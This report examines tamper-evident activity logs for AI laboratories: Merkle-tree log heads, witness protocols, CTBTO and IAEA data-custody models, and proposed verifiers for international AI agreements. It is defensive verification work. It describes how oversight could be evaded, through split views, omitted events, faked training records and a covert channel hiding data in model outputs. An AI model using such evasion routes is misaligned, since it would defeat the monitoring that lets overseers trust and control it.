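# An international agency as custodian of AI activity log heads

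## What is a log head, and what does an outsider gain by keeping one?

Laboratories that build advanced AI keep activity logs of what their systems do, with one entry for each event, such as an AI agent sending a message, a staff member approving a request, or a training job starting on a block of chips. The laboratory writes the log, stores it and decides who reads it, so an outsider who receives a copy a year later has only the laboratory's word that nobody has edited it. A log head partly solves this problem. It is a short signed statement that gives the number of entries in the log at one moment and a fingerprint computed from all of them. Anyone who keeps the head can later check whether the log still contains the same entries, even if they did not read them at the time.

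Governments have the same difficulty with one another. If two states agreed to limits on AI development, each would want assurance that the other's laboratories were not altering their records. They could lodge the heads with an international agency built like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, or the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors for nuclear explosions with a worldwide network of sensors. No agency appears to do this today. The closest working model for the heads themselves is on the internet, where browser makers have relied for about a decade on public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

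### What goes into the log

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by calling other software, leaving records as it works. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists the kinds of record that matter to an auditor: messages between agents, human approval requests, the parameters and results of each tool call, intermediate files, policy decisions and snapshots of system state. With all these records, an investigator could reconstruct who asked for what and which person approved it.

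Training jobs produce different records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a training transcript that covers the model's architecture, data and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). It also suggests that individual chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in their memory, or a short fingerprint of it. Laboratories would be especially reluctant to give much of this to a foreign inspector, so a method that shares only fingerprints is attractive.

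### From many entries to one hash

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from data of any length. The common SHA-256 function returns 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash or to recover the data from the hash alone, although anyone who guesses the data can check the guess by hashing it.

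A Merkle tree lets an outsider check part of a log without rereading all of it, which would be necessary if the laboratory hashed the log as one file. The laboratory hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes an early log of this type for a similar case, in which a group of auditors keeps an untrusted logger honest by demanding proofs.

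The exact definition in wide use comes from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for logs of website certificates. For a log of n entries, let k be the largest power of two smaller than n. Then:

- root(one entry) = H(0x00 ‖ entry)
- root(n entries) = H(0x01 ‖ root(first k entries) ‖ root(remaining n − k entries))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The byte 0x00 marks a single entry and 0x01 marks a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

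A log head is the root hash with a little more information attached. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, one of a set of shared cryptography specifications known as C2SP, prescribes one line each for the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash, followed by the operator's signature. As Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the signature commits the operator to each root hash and makes misbehaviour undeniable.

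### A log of four entries that grows to six

Suppose a laboratory's log has four entries. An agent asks to run a script (1), an engineer approves (2), the agent copies a file to an outside server (3), and a training job starts (4). A, B, C and D are the hashes of the four entries, AB is the hash of A and B together, CD is the hash of C and D together, and the root hash, ABCD, is the hash of AB and CD together. The laboratory signs a head containing the log's size, four, and the root hash ABCD, and gives it to an outsider, who keeps it.

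Two more entries arrive, with hashes E and F. The tree now looks like this:

```
              ABCDEF
             /      \
         ABCD        \
        /    \        \
      AB      CD       EF
     /  \    /  \     /  \
    A    B  C    D   E    F
    |    |  |    |   |    |
    1    2  3    4   5    6
```

The laboratory signs a second head, with size six and root hash ABCDEF. To show that it has only added entries, it sends the outsider a consistency proof, here a single hash, EF. The outsider takes the old root ABCD from the file, hashes it together with EF and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries have not changed. The outsider learns nothing about what any of the six entries contain.

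Suppose the laboratory now rewrites entry three to say that the agent copied the file to an internal server instead. The hash C changes to C\*, so CD becomes C\*D, ABCD becomes ABC\*D, and the root for six entries changes too. The laboratory signs a head with this new root and must send a consistency proof with it. The outsider checks the proof starting from the old head, ABCD. Hashing ABCD with EF does not give the new root, and finding a substitute for EF that does would require breaking the hash function.

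The laboratory could instead leave the official tree alone and show an inspector a doctored paper copy of entry three. An inclusion proof would expose the change. For entry three in the four-entry log, the proof consists of the hashes D and AB. The inspector hashes the entry to get C, combines it with D to get CD, then combines AB with CD and compares the result with the filed root ABCD. If the entry was doctored, the two won't match. If the laboratory hands over the whole log, the inspector can rebuild the tree from the bottom, and a missing or reordered entry will also produce a root that doesn't match the filed one.

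These proofs stay small as the log grows, because each doubling adds only one level to the tree. According to Laurie and colleagues, the number of hashes in a consistency proof is at most the base-two logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one. For 80 million entries, that is 28 hashes, or just under 900 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies certificate-style logs to the actions of AI agents, cites Crosby and Wallach's figure of 3 KB for a log of that size.

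A failed proof shows that the log has changed since the head was issued, but not why. On the web, the cause has usually been mundane. On 30 June 2021 Google's monitoring found a fault in Yeti2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, traced it to one flipped bit in the hash of a single entry. The genuine entry could no longer match the tree, and repairing the log would have required breaking the hash function. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025. Four involved heads that contradicted each other, and all four had innocent causes: one operator reused a signing key for a test log, another pointed a test system at live storage and damaged two logs, and a third botched a recovery. Ayer attributes only one of the 23 failures to a security compromise.

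That record is a reason to investigate before accusing anyone. It is weaker evidence of how often an AI laboratory's log would break because of deliberate tampering, since a laboratory under a treaty might gain far more from rewriting its log than the operator of a certificate log would.

### Two versions of the same log

The laboratory can cheat without any single outsider detecting it by keeping two logs under one name. It shows the true entry three to its own government and the rewritten one to a foreign inspector, and from then on it adds the same new entries to both logs. Each outsider receives a series of heads, each consistent with the one before. This is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view can defeat their auditing methods, and leave the remedy outside their specification.

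Outsiders can detect a laboratory that shows them different versions of its log by comparing heads. If two outsiders hold heads for six entries and the root hashes differ, the laboratory's signatures on both prove that it showed two versions. If one holds a head at six entries and the other at nine, they can ask the laboratory for a consistency proof between the two, which it cannot produce if the heads come from conflicting versions. A head kept by one person therefore guards against later rewriting of the version that person saw, but guarding against a second version requires comparing heads with at least one other person. This is the simplest argument for sending heads to a common place.

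### What a witness checks before it signs

Comparison by hand is slow, and certificate logs and similar systems increasingly hand the job to witnesses. A witness is an outside party whose computer checks each new head against the last one it signed and then adds its own signature, or cosignature. The C2SP specification *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the procedure. Take the honest laboratory above, which submits its head for six entries, names four as the old size and attaches the hash EF:

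1. The witness looks up the log's name. If the log is not on its list, it refuses.
2. It verifies the laboratory's signature with the public key it has on file.
3. It checks that the old size is no larger than the new one.
4. It checks that the old size, four, is the size of the last head it signed for this log. If not, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record, so that the laboratory can come back with the right proof.
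5. It works through the consistency proof. If the proof fails, the witness must not sign, but it may keep the request, which could be evidence of misbehaviour.
6. If the old and new sizes are equal, it checks that the root hashes are identical too.
7. It saves the new head, and only then replies with its signature and the time.

Steps 4 and 7 must happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrived together, one for six entries and one for nine, the witness might save the head for nine and then overwrite it with the head for six. It would then have no record of the last three entries, which it had already vouched for, and the laboratory could replace them.

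Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, another C2SP specification, a witness's signature means only that, at the stated time, this was the largest consistent head the witness had observed for the log. It does not cover heads that the laboratory sent elsewhere. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but detecting split views takes several, and a verifier can require a fixed number of signatures, called a quorum. The witness signs the first head on trust, with an empty proof, because it has no earlier head to compare it with. It therefore cannot detect anything the laboratory did to its log before that day.

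*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) probably describes the closest design to what an AI laboratory would need. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and has no official standing. The design covers records of agents' actions, among other things. The entries stay on the producer's premises and only the heads leave. Mih adds two rules that the C2SP witness protocol lacks. A producer that publishes heads must declare the longest interval between them, so that others can notice when one is missing, and a witness run by the producer does not count.

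The declared interval also limits backdating. A laboratory can write any date into an entry, but the entry must have existed by the time of the first witnessed head that covers it. With one head a minute, a laboratory has about a minute, plus whatever time the witness takes, to invent an entry and pass it off as one made at the time. Entries added after the latest witnessed head are unprotected until the next one.

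### Storing heads, signing heads and mirroring entries

An agency could take on any of three jobs, and they differ a good deal in what they expose.

| Job | What the holder keeps | What the holder learns | What the holder can settle later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing heads | Every head, with its date | The log's name, its size and the rhythm of its growth | Whether entries that the laboratory produces now match the head from a past date |
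| Signing heads after a check | At least the latest head | The same, plus a few hashes from each proof | Whether the log only grew between one signed head and the next |
| Mirroring | The entries themselves | Whatever the entries contain | What the log contained, even if the laboratory has lost or destroyed its copy |

The C2SP protocol requires a witness, which signs log heads, to remember only the most recent head for each log. That is enough to catch the next rewrite, but not to settle a dispute about what the log contained on a particular day in the past. It also leaves the witness poorly placed if a thief steals the laboratory's signing key and starts issuing forged heads. Mih therefore advises witnesses to keep every head, and a custodian that has to answer for old records would need to do the same.

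According to Mih, a head reveals the log's size and the timing of heads and nothing else, but even that is useful to a rival, who could infer from a log suddenly growing ten times faster that a large project has begun. Mih mentions padding the log with reserved entries as a defence but does not specify how to do it. A consistency proof can leak information in a subtler way, because some of its hashes can be hashes of single entries. If an entry is short and predictable, such as "training job started", a witness could hash likely candidates until one matches. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, had this problem with email addresses, which could still be guessed offline after plain hashing. He used a keyed hash, which only the log's operator can compute but anyone can verify with the operator's help. For an AI laboratory, a simpler fix would be to add a long random number to each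 record before hashing it.

Mirroring gives the holder the most and requires the most from the laboratory. Under *Transparency Log Mirrors*, the C2SP specification for this job, a mirror may sign a head only after it has durably saved every entry the head covers, and it must then make its copy publicly accessible. No AI laboratory would agree to publish a readable log. As an intermediate arrangement, an agency could mirror a log like Mih's, in which an entry is normally just the hash of a record that the laboratory stores separately. The agency would hold every hash and could build every proof without the laboratory's cooperation, but it could not read the records. It would depend on the laboratory for those, and Valsorda's keyserver shows the risk. If the operator loses an original, outsiders cannot tell the loss from a refusal to show it.

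### What a head cannot show

A log head covers only what somebody put into the log. An agent that runs outside the logging system, or a training job on machines not connected to it, leaves no trace in any head. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for recording the actions of AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. It protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all of them do. Mih points out that a producer may also have logs other than the witnessed one. This is a serious gap for an agency, because a laboratory with something to hide would find it easier to leave an event out than to forge one. Closing the gap takes evidence from outside the log, such as a register of data centers or records from the chips.

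The witness cannot detect false entries, because it sees only hashes. A laboratory could fill its log with hashes of blank files and still collect a valid signature for every head. Entries about training runs can be tested, but this takes much more work than keeping the head. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a verifier could pick random pairs of neighbouring snapshots of a model and repeat the training between them to see whether the declared data and code lead from one to the other. It also describes how a laboratory might cheat, for example with "training" code that overwrites the model with values computed in advance. For ordinary use of a model, the verifier would rerun a random sample of requests.

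The head does make such tests harder to evade. Without it, a laboratory that learns which week the inspectors want to examine can compose a plausible record for that week. A laboratory whose heads are held by an outsider has to commit to a record as events happen, before it knows what anyone will ask, and all later evidence has to agree with that record. It can still avoid detection if it falsifies the record at the time and keeps the later evidence consistent with it.

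A head also does not show whether an activity was allowed. Transparency.dev gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices. A witness can confirm that the list of releases has only grown, but cannot tell whether a given release is legitimate. Somebody has to read the entries and compare them with a rule. Valsorda writes that transparency logs "are useless without monitoring". Anyone may read the logs on the web because they are public, but an AI laboratory's entries are secret, so the right to see the entries behind a head has to come from an agreement.

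### The storage arithmetic

Suppose that 100 sites each send one 200-byte head a minute all year. That makes 100 × 60 × 24 × 365, or about 52.6 million heads a year, which take up 10.5 GB and would fit on a cheap memory stick. The 200-byte size is realistic for an older type of signature, since the example head in *Transparency Log Checkpoints* is about 208 bytes.

C2SP now recommends a newer signature type, ML-DSA-44, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. A head signed this way takes about 3.4 kB in C2SP's text encoding, and a year's heads take about 177 GB. If the custodian adds its own ML-DSA-44 signature to each head, the total roughly doubles, which still fits on a laptop. The storage needed for mirroring has no comparable limit, especially if the laboratories log full model weights rather than hashes of them.

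The computing load is modest as well. A hundred sites at one head a minute send fewer than two heads a second. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page, which names three people as the operators, reports load-testing a witness at 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs. Dependable service is less developed than capacity. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 dedicated witness devices, but IPng Networks runs its witnesses on a best-effort basis and gives no launch date for a production version, and Google says it is still preparing its own.

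## How do nuclear agencies hold monitoring data from their member states?

The CTBTO and the IAEA have both held monitoring data from their member states for decades. The CTBTO forwards the data to its members, who decide what it means, while the IAEA keeps it confidential and has its own staff draw the conclusions. An agency that held AI log heads would have to choose one of these practices or combine them.

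### Stations owned by the countries they watch

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. To detect violations, its members are building a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations had passed certification by the end of 2025.

| Type of station | What it picks up | Certified | Planned |
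|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Vibrations in the ground, reported in near real time | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Vibrations in the ground, reported on request | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the atmosphere | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

Under the test-ban treaty, as printed in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the agency's staff have authority over the monitoring network, but each station belongs to the state responsible for it. That state is usually the host, which also runs the station. China, for example, is responsible for the seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou, which would pick up a Chinese test. The network's designers therefore had to explain why anyone else should believe the readings, and an AI laboratory that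 writes its own log is in a similar position.

### How a station signs its data

Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a set of slides from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the procedure:

1. The operator locks the equipment in a vault, cabinet or building fitted with a switch that detects intrusion.
2. A seismic, hydroacoustic or infrasound station reports the state of the switch inside its data stream, so Vienna receives it together with the measurements. A radionuclide station sends a message when the state changes.
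3. A security token, a small device that handles cryptographic keys, generates a private key for signing and a public key for checking. The public key goes to a certificate authority, which vouches that it belongs to that station.
4. The station attaches a signature to each block of data.
5. The International Data Centre in Vienna and the members' own data centres fetch the station's certificate and check the signature. If the check fails, the centre in Vienna does not use the data to detect events.

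Commands sent to a station are signed too. If staff in Vienna order a calibration, the station checks the signature before carrying it out. The system also publishes lists of revoked certificates that record when each one was valid. Without these dates, nobody could check a ten-year-old signature. A custodian of log heads would need the same record of old keys.

An earlier Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key signatures for monitoring that involves many states. With a public key, every member can check a station's signature, but only the station can produce it. If the station instead shared one secret key with everyone who needs to check its data, any of them could forge the data. Public-key signatures also mean that members don't have to trust Vienna, because altering the data there would break the signature.

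The signature proves that the data have not changed since the station signed them, but not that the sensor's readings were genuine, and the intrusion switch sits in a building that the host state controls. Analysts therefore watch each station's background readings for sudden changes and compare its signals with those of other stations. According to Coxhead and Jepsen's *Putting the CTBT into practice* (2009), many stations cover overlapping areas and most events of interest would register at several stations, usually in different countries, so a state that doctored its own readings would still have to explain those of its neighbours.

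If an AI agent copies a file inside a laboratory, no instrument in another country registers it, so an agency could not check the activity log by comparing stations. The signing procedure would work almost unchanged for log heads, but the agency would need other evidence in place of that comparison, such as records from chips or electricity meters.

### From the station to every capital

The stations' data reach Vienna over a dedicated network of satellite, mobile, internet and land links. The CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, a guide on the agency's website, gives the timetable. Computers in Vienna send members a first automatic list of events one hour after the ground shakes, and fuller lists after four and six hours. Analysts correct the results and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Radioactive traces take longer because the wind may need days or weeks to carry them to a station.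 An expert report follows about three days after a station collects a sample, and analysts use weather data to trace the air back to where it may have come from.

In 2009 Coxhead and Jepsen wrote that the system reported around 100 events a day, nearly all of them natural. Automated sorting is improving. In 2025 the members' technical working group accepted NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that groups signals by event, as the analysts' starting point.

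Members can get the raw data as well as the bulletins. The treaty requires the agency to store all data, raw and processed, and to give every member "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to them. The archive now covers about 30 years. Authorised users in each country connect through a secure account, and more than 100 national data centres and tsunami warning centres are connected.

In log terminology, the International Data Centre is a mirror, since it holds the measurements themselves rather than fingerprints of them. Signatures alone would not stop a station from rewriting its history, because the operator still has the signing key and could sign a second version of earlier data. But the operator could not take back the first version from Vienna or from the members that had downloaded it.

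The CTBTO network carried an average of 36 GB of data and reports a day in 2025. A year's log heads from 100 AI sites would total 10.5 GB, less than a third of one day's traffic. Keeping the links running is harder than handling the volume. In 2025 they were available 96.6% of the time, equivalent to about 12 days of outage, against a target of 99.5%. The CTBTO attributes the shortfall largely to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. Without those sites, availability was 99.60%.

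A custodian of log heads should expect such gaps and not treat every one as a sign of cheating. A missed head also does less damage than a missed seismic reading, because the next head covers the entries added during the gap, though those entries are unprotected until it arrives.

### The members own the data and make the judgement

The CTBTO says of its International Data Centre that "the data belong to the Member States". The agency can't withhold a seismic record from one member as a favour to another. The treaty makes an exception for confidential information about civil and military activities learned during verification, which would matter most during an on-site inspection.

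Under the other rule, the member states decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The protocol to the CTBTO's treaty requires the centre to screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear, and to give a numerical measure of how well each event meets the screening criteria. It leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states. The centre can report an explosion-like event at a given place and depth, but it can't declare that the country there broke the treaty.

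This gives governments a lot of work. Coxhead and Jepsen point out that national data centres have to do the analysis that agency staff do under IAEA safeguards or the Chemical Weapons Convention. They see this as both a problem and an opportunity, since states have to build the capacity but can decide how to do so and can pool their efforts. The protocol also helps states with few seismologists. The centre will run a state's own screening criteria on its bulletins, install the state's software in Vienna, or have experts analyse a particular event, all free of charge within reason. Every member can see the results of the expert analysis, including the one under suspicion.

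Leaving judgement to the members protects the agency, because no government can accuse it of a false verdict if it never gives one. It also means no neutral body will settle the matter. Two governments can look at the same reviewed bulletin and disagree, and the outcome may depend on which has more allies.

### What the missing ratifications prevent

The treaty has 187 signatories but is not in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it, and some have not. Until then, a Preparatory Commission stands in for the permanent organisation and runs the network provisionally.

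Members have received monitoring data even though the treaty is not in force. Coxhead and Jepsen report that the system detected the North Korean tests of 2006 and 2009 and gave members timely and accurate information about them. But members cannot yet use the treaty's procedures for following up on a suspicious event. Under these, a member asked for an explanation would have to reply within 48 hours. Any member could also request an inspection, which would go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council agreed. Up to 40 people would then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days. The CTBTO is training stand-in inspectors and chose Namibia to host a large field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

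An AI agency could borrow this sequence and start collecting log heads before governments had agreed on anything else. The heads would be less useful on their own than seismic data, because an analyst can learn something about an event from a seismic record even if nobody visits the site. An agency with log heads but no right to see the entries would mostly be storing evidence for a future agreement.

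### Cameras and seals at the IAEA

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and calls this work safeguards. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

Inspectors cannot watch every container of spent fuel in person, so they count the fuel, seal the container and leave a camera running. On the next visit they check the seal and review the images. If both are in order, they need not count the fuel again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Similarly, an agency that holds a log head can check that the earlier entries in an activity log have not been changed.

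By the end of June 2025, the IAEA safeguards department had about 55,600 active items in its asset register, at headquarters and in 59 states, at a cost of over €259 million. These include computers, laboratory equipment and software as well as cameras. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. The agency is replacing an older seal, which inspectors had to send back to headquarters, with one they can check on the spot. It has also installed laser systems that detect intrusion into storage areas at five facilities in four states, as an alternative to sealing each cask.

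Remote data transmission sends readings from unattended equipment to IAEA headquarters or a regional office without a visit. It saves inspectors time and warns the agency early when a device is failing. In Ukraine, the equipment has helped the agency maintain continuity of knowledge at sites that inspectors had difficulty reaching, and the safeguards for a new central store of spent fuel at Chornobyl also rely on this equipment. The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other field systems exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025. This figure is not comparable with the CTBTO's 96.6%, because the IAEA bases its figure on system failures per use, while the CTBTO measures the share of time its links were up.

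The IAEA also has to review its surveillance images itself, whereas the CTBTO can leave part of its analysis to its member states. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning software to review images at seven facilities in Canada, which substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on them.

### Confidential files and a yearly conclusion

Monitoring data from member states go to the IAEA's secretariat and, with some exceptions, stay there. Under joint-use arrangements, for example, a national or regional authority may supply the cameras and share them with the agency. States submit their declarations through a secure portal, and other members do not receive them. By June 2025, 127 states, the European Commission and a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency had joined the portal. Some of the rules for inspections are also confidential. In September 2025, the IAEA's Director General described a new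 agreement on inspections in Iran only in general terms because, as a safeguards implementing document, "it is not a public one" (IAEA, 2025).

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains how the secretariat reaches its conclusions. Analysts combine what a state declares, what inspectors and instruments find, and other information such as satellite pictures, trade records and news reports, and look for contradictions. They assess each state's nuclear programme about once a year. If a factory declares a certain amount of uranium, for instance, analysts compare the figure with the agency's own measurements and test statistically whether measurement error could explain the difference.

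The IAEA's secretariat can also refuse to reach a conclusion. In January 2026 it warned Iran's government by letter that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no diversion had taken place (IAEA, 2026). The CTBTO's staff have no power to issue such a warning.

One of Krawec's proposals for AI is a hardware inventory, in which a developer or data center operator would list all its chips, servers and networking equipment. She wants companies to submit the list privately to a central authority, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA, because developers might be more willing to take part if their information stayed confidential. She rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because it needs an authority with the power to demand the lists.

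### What each model would do with a log head

We call the CTBTO's practice the open relay model and the IAEA's the confidential verifier model. If a laboratory sends an agency a head for nine entries, and the last head on file covers six, the agency in either model first checks the signature and the consistency proof, then saves the head with the date. The models differ after that.

An open relay sends the head and the proof to all its members within minutes. Each member can repeat the check on its own computer, which takes far less expertise than reading a seismic record. A member that has received a different nine-entry head from the same laboratory will notice at once, so the relay is good at exposing split views. If the proof fails, the agency notifies every member and attaches both heads, but leaves them to find out whether the laboratory cheated or a disk broke. However, every member,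 including the laboratory's foreign rivals, also learns how fast the laboratory's log is growing. The CTBTO has less of this problem because seismic records reveal few commercial secrets.

A confidential verifier puts the head in its file on that state and tells the other members nothing. Its analysts treat the log as a claim to test, as they would a state's declaration. If the laboratory has declared that a training run ended in March and its log keeps growing at the same rate in April, they ask why. Later, inspectors may choose some of the nine entries, read them at the laboratory and check them against the head with inclusion proofs. At the end of the year, the members see a conclusion and have to trust the staff who wrote it. The agency could not detect a split view unless other holders sent it their heads.

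| | Open relay (Coxhead and Jepsen on the CTBTO) | Confidential verifier (Krawec on the IAEA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees a log head | All members, on the day it arrives | The agency's staff |
| Who can detect a split view | Any member that holds another head | The agency, if others send it their heads |
| Who decides whether a rule was broken | Each member government | The agency's staff |
| What a rival learns | The log's size and rate of growth | Little beyond the yearly conclusion |
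| What members must trust | Their own analysts | The agency's competence and discretion |

An agency could combine the two approaches. It could relay the heads to everyone, because checking them is mechanical and benefits from having many checkers, and examine the entries in confidence, because judging them requires reading company secrets.

If the laboratories objected to revealing the size of their logs, the agency could keep the heads too and send the members only a hash of each one. In a later dispute, the members could hash the head the agency presented and confirm that it was the one received on the date in question. A significant drawback is that the members would have to rely on the agency for the consistency checks. Neither Vienna agency works this way today, so the idea is untested there.

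### What past treaties chose

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines how earlier agreements divided the work of inspection, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under some mechanisms, the parties inspect each other. Under others, the treaty creates a new organisation to inspect or delegates the job to an existing one.

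In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms rely on the parties' own inspectors and 4.9% on an institution's. In treaties among many states, institutions supply the inspectors in 47.4% of the mechanisms. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that this supports continuous monitoring of computing power under a multilateral AI treaty, with on-site inspections as a backstop. They propose a new organisation that would resemble the chemical weapons agency in its institutions and the CTBTO in its monitoring. It would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and information that companies volunteer. Log heads could fit into the last category.

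The counts describe what governments have been willing to sign, and the gap between 4.9% and 47.4% is too large to dismiss. But they come from a blog post that grew out of a two-day research event, and the numbers behind them are small. If every mechanism counts as either bilateral or multilateral, the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages are 3 of 61 and 18 of 38, which means the whole database has 21 mechanisms with institutional inspectors. The ratio of eight or nine for remote monitoring could shift noticeably if someone classified a few mechanisms differently. Mechanisms within one treaty are also not independent choices, since the same negotiators wrote them.

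Slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms do not use institutional inspectors, so the multilateral figure is also less favourable to an agency than it first appears. The counts do not show whether any of the mechanisms caught a violation, or whether an institution made remote monitoring possible. A treaty with 180 members and a worldwide subject may need both an institution and remote monitoring. By contrast, Soviet and American inspectors lived beside each other's missile factories for years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

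If a hundred governments agreed to limits on AI, there would be some precedent for a common agency. If only the United States and China agreed, nearly all the precedents would be for each country sending its own inspectors and keeping the other's log heads itself.

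## What would an international agency add to log heads kept by labs or governments?

If only two countries limited AI development, each government could keep the other's log heads. A lab could keep its own, its home government could collect them, and volunteers could sign and store them, as some already do for website certificates. An agency is worth creating for this purpose only if it does something the other holders can't. Researchers who design verification for AI agreements have written much more about how to produce and check the records than about who should hold them.

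### Who receives the records in existing proposals

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, a company or government (the "Prover") tries to show that it is keeping to the rules, and a "Verifier" checks. The paper describes six ways of checking: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It does not cover "what organizations should carry them out". The Verifier could be a government body or a third party, and nuclear agreements have used both.

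The choice of Verifier matters most for access to intelligence. Unlike governments, an agency has no spies, so it would depend on tips from its members, who decide what to pass on.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mainly about how the United States and China would check each other. But the simplest method it offers for locating AI chips uses international inspectors, who would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. It also describes compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier test it, and then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. This registry is an activity log, and the operator could rewrite it undetected before the verifier arrives unless an outsider holds its heads.

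In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states assess each other's compliance. The report treats the type of institution as one of several political options and gives it about two of more than 160 pages. It puts more weight on a data center that both sides have inspected and trust, where a verifier could test secret models without seeing them. They estimate that states cannot verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

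The design closest to a deposit of log heads comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They propose a gateway device on the links between a data center and the outside world, which would work as follows:

1. Inspectors monitor the building, so that all traffic has to pass through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet where somebody could hide a message, such as port numbers. The replacement values are random, and both sides generate them together so that neither controls them. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
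3. The gateway hashes the content and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. An optical splitter gives the Prover a copy, which lets it confirm that nothing else leaves.
4. The Prover stores the content itself for as long as the agreement requires.
5. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes. The Prover must send the matching content to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and compares the result with the hash.

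The Verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If the Prover misreported one record in a thousand, a sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%.

The largest gap in an ordinary activity log is that the laboratory decides what goes into it. The gateway narrows this gap by hashing whatever crosses the boundary, including traffic the laboratory would rather leave out. It does not directly detect a computation whose results stay inside. The design is also untested as a whole. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide 40 megabits a second in the model's own answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

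An agency acting as the Verifier would need a lot of storage if it kept every hash. A cluster of 100,000 chips that sends its users one token at a time (a word or part of one) would produce up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The laboratory would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of content, on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and hashing longer runs of packets would cut it by orders of magnitude. Log heads would reduce the Verifier's share further. If the gateway combined each minute's hashes into a Merkle tree, the Verifier could keep one 200-byte head a minute, or about 105 megabytes a year for each site. The laboratory would keep the rest and supply an inclusion proof for each hash the Verifier picked.

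The paper does not name an organisation as the Verifier. Anyone both sides allow to receive the hashes could fill the role, so candidates have to be compared on other grounds.

### Five possible holders

The entries in this table are judgements, since nobody has yet run the comparison on AI logs.

| Holder | Would it notice a rewritten log? | Would it report it? | Would others believe it? | Would it still hold the heads in 20 years? |
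|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Yes, unless an intruder hid the change | Not if it did the rewriting | No | Only if the company survives and wants to |
| Its own government | Yes, if it runs the check | Doubtful if the country gains from the breach | Allies might, rivals would not | Probably, though it could classify or destroy them |
| A rival state | Yes, and it has the strongest motive to look | When it suits | On signed evidence, yes; on its word alone, no | Probably, in a secret archive |
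| Private or volunteer witnesses | Yes, while their machines are running | Yes, in public | On signed evidence, yes, but governments could ignore them | Unlikely without steady funding |
| An international agency | Yes | Yes, if its rules require it | More widely than the others | Probably, while members keep paying |

A lab's own copy of the log heads is useless as a check on the lab, but it protects the lab from false accusations. A lab that keeps every head with the witness's signature can show what it sent and when.

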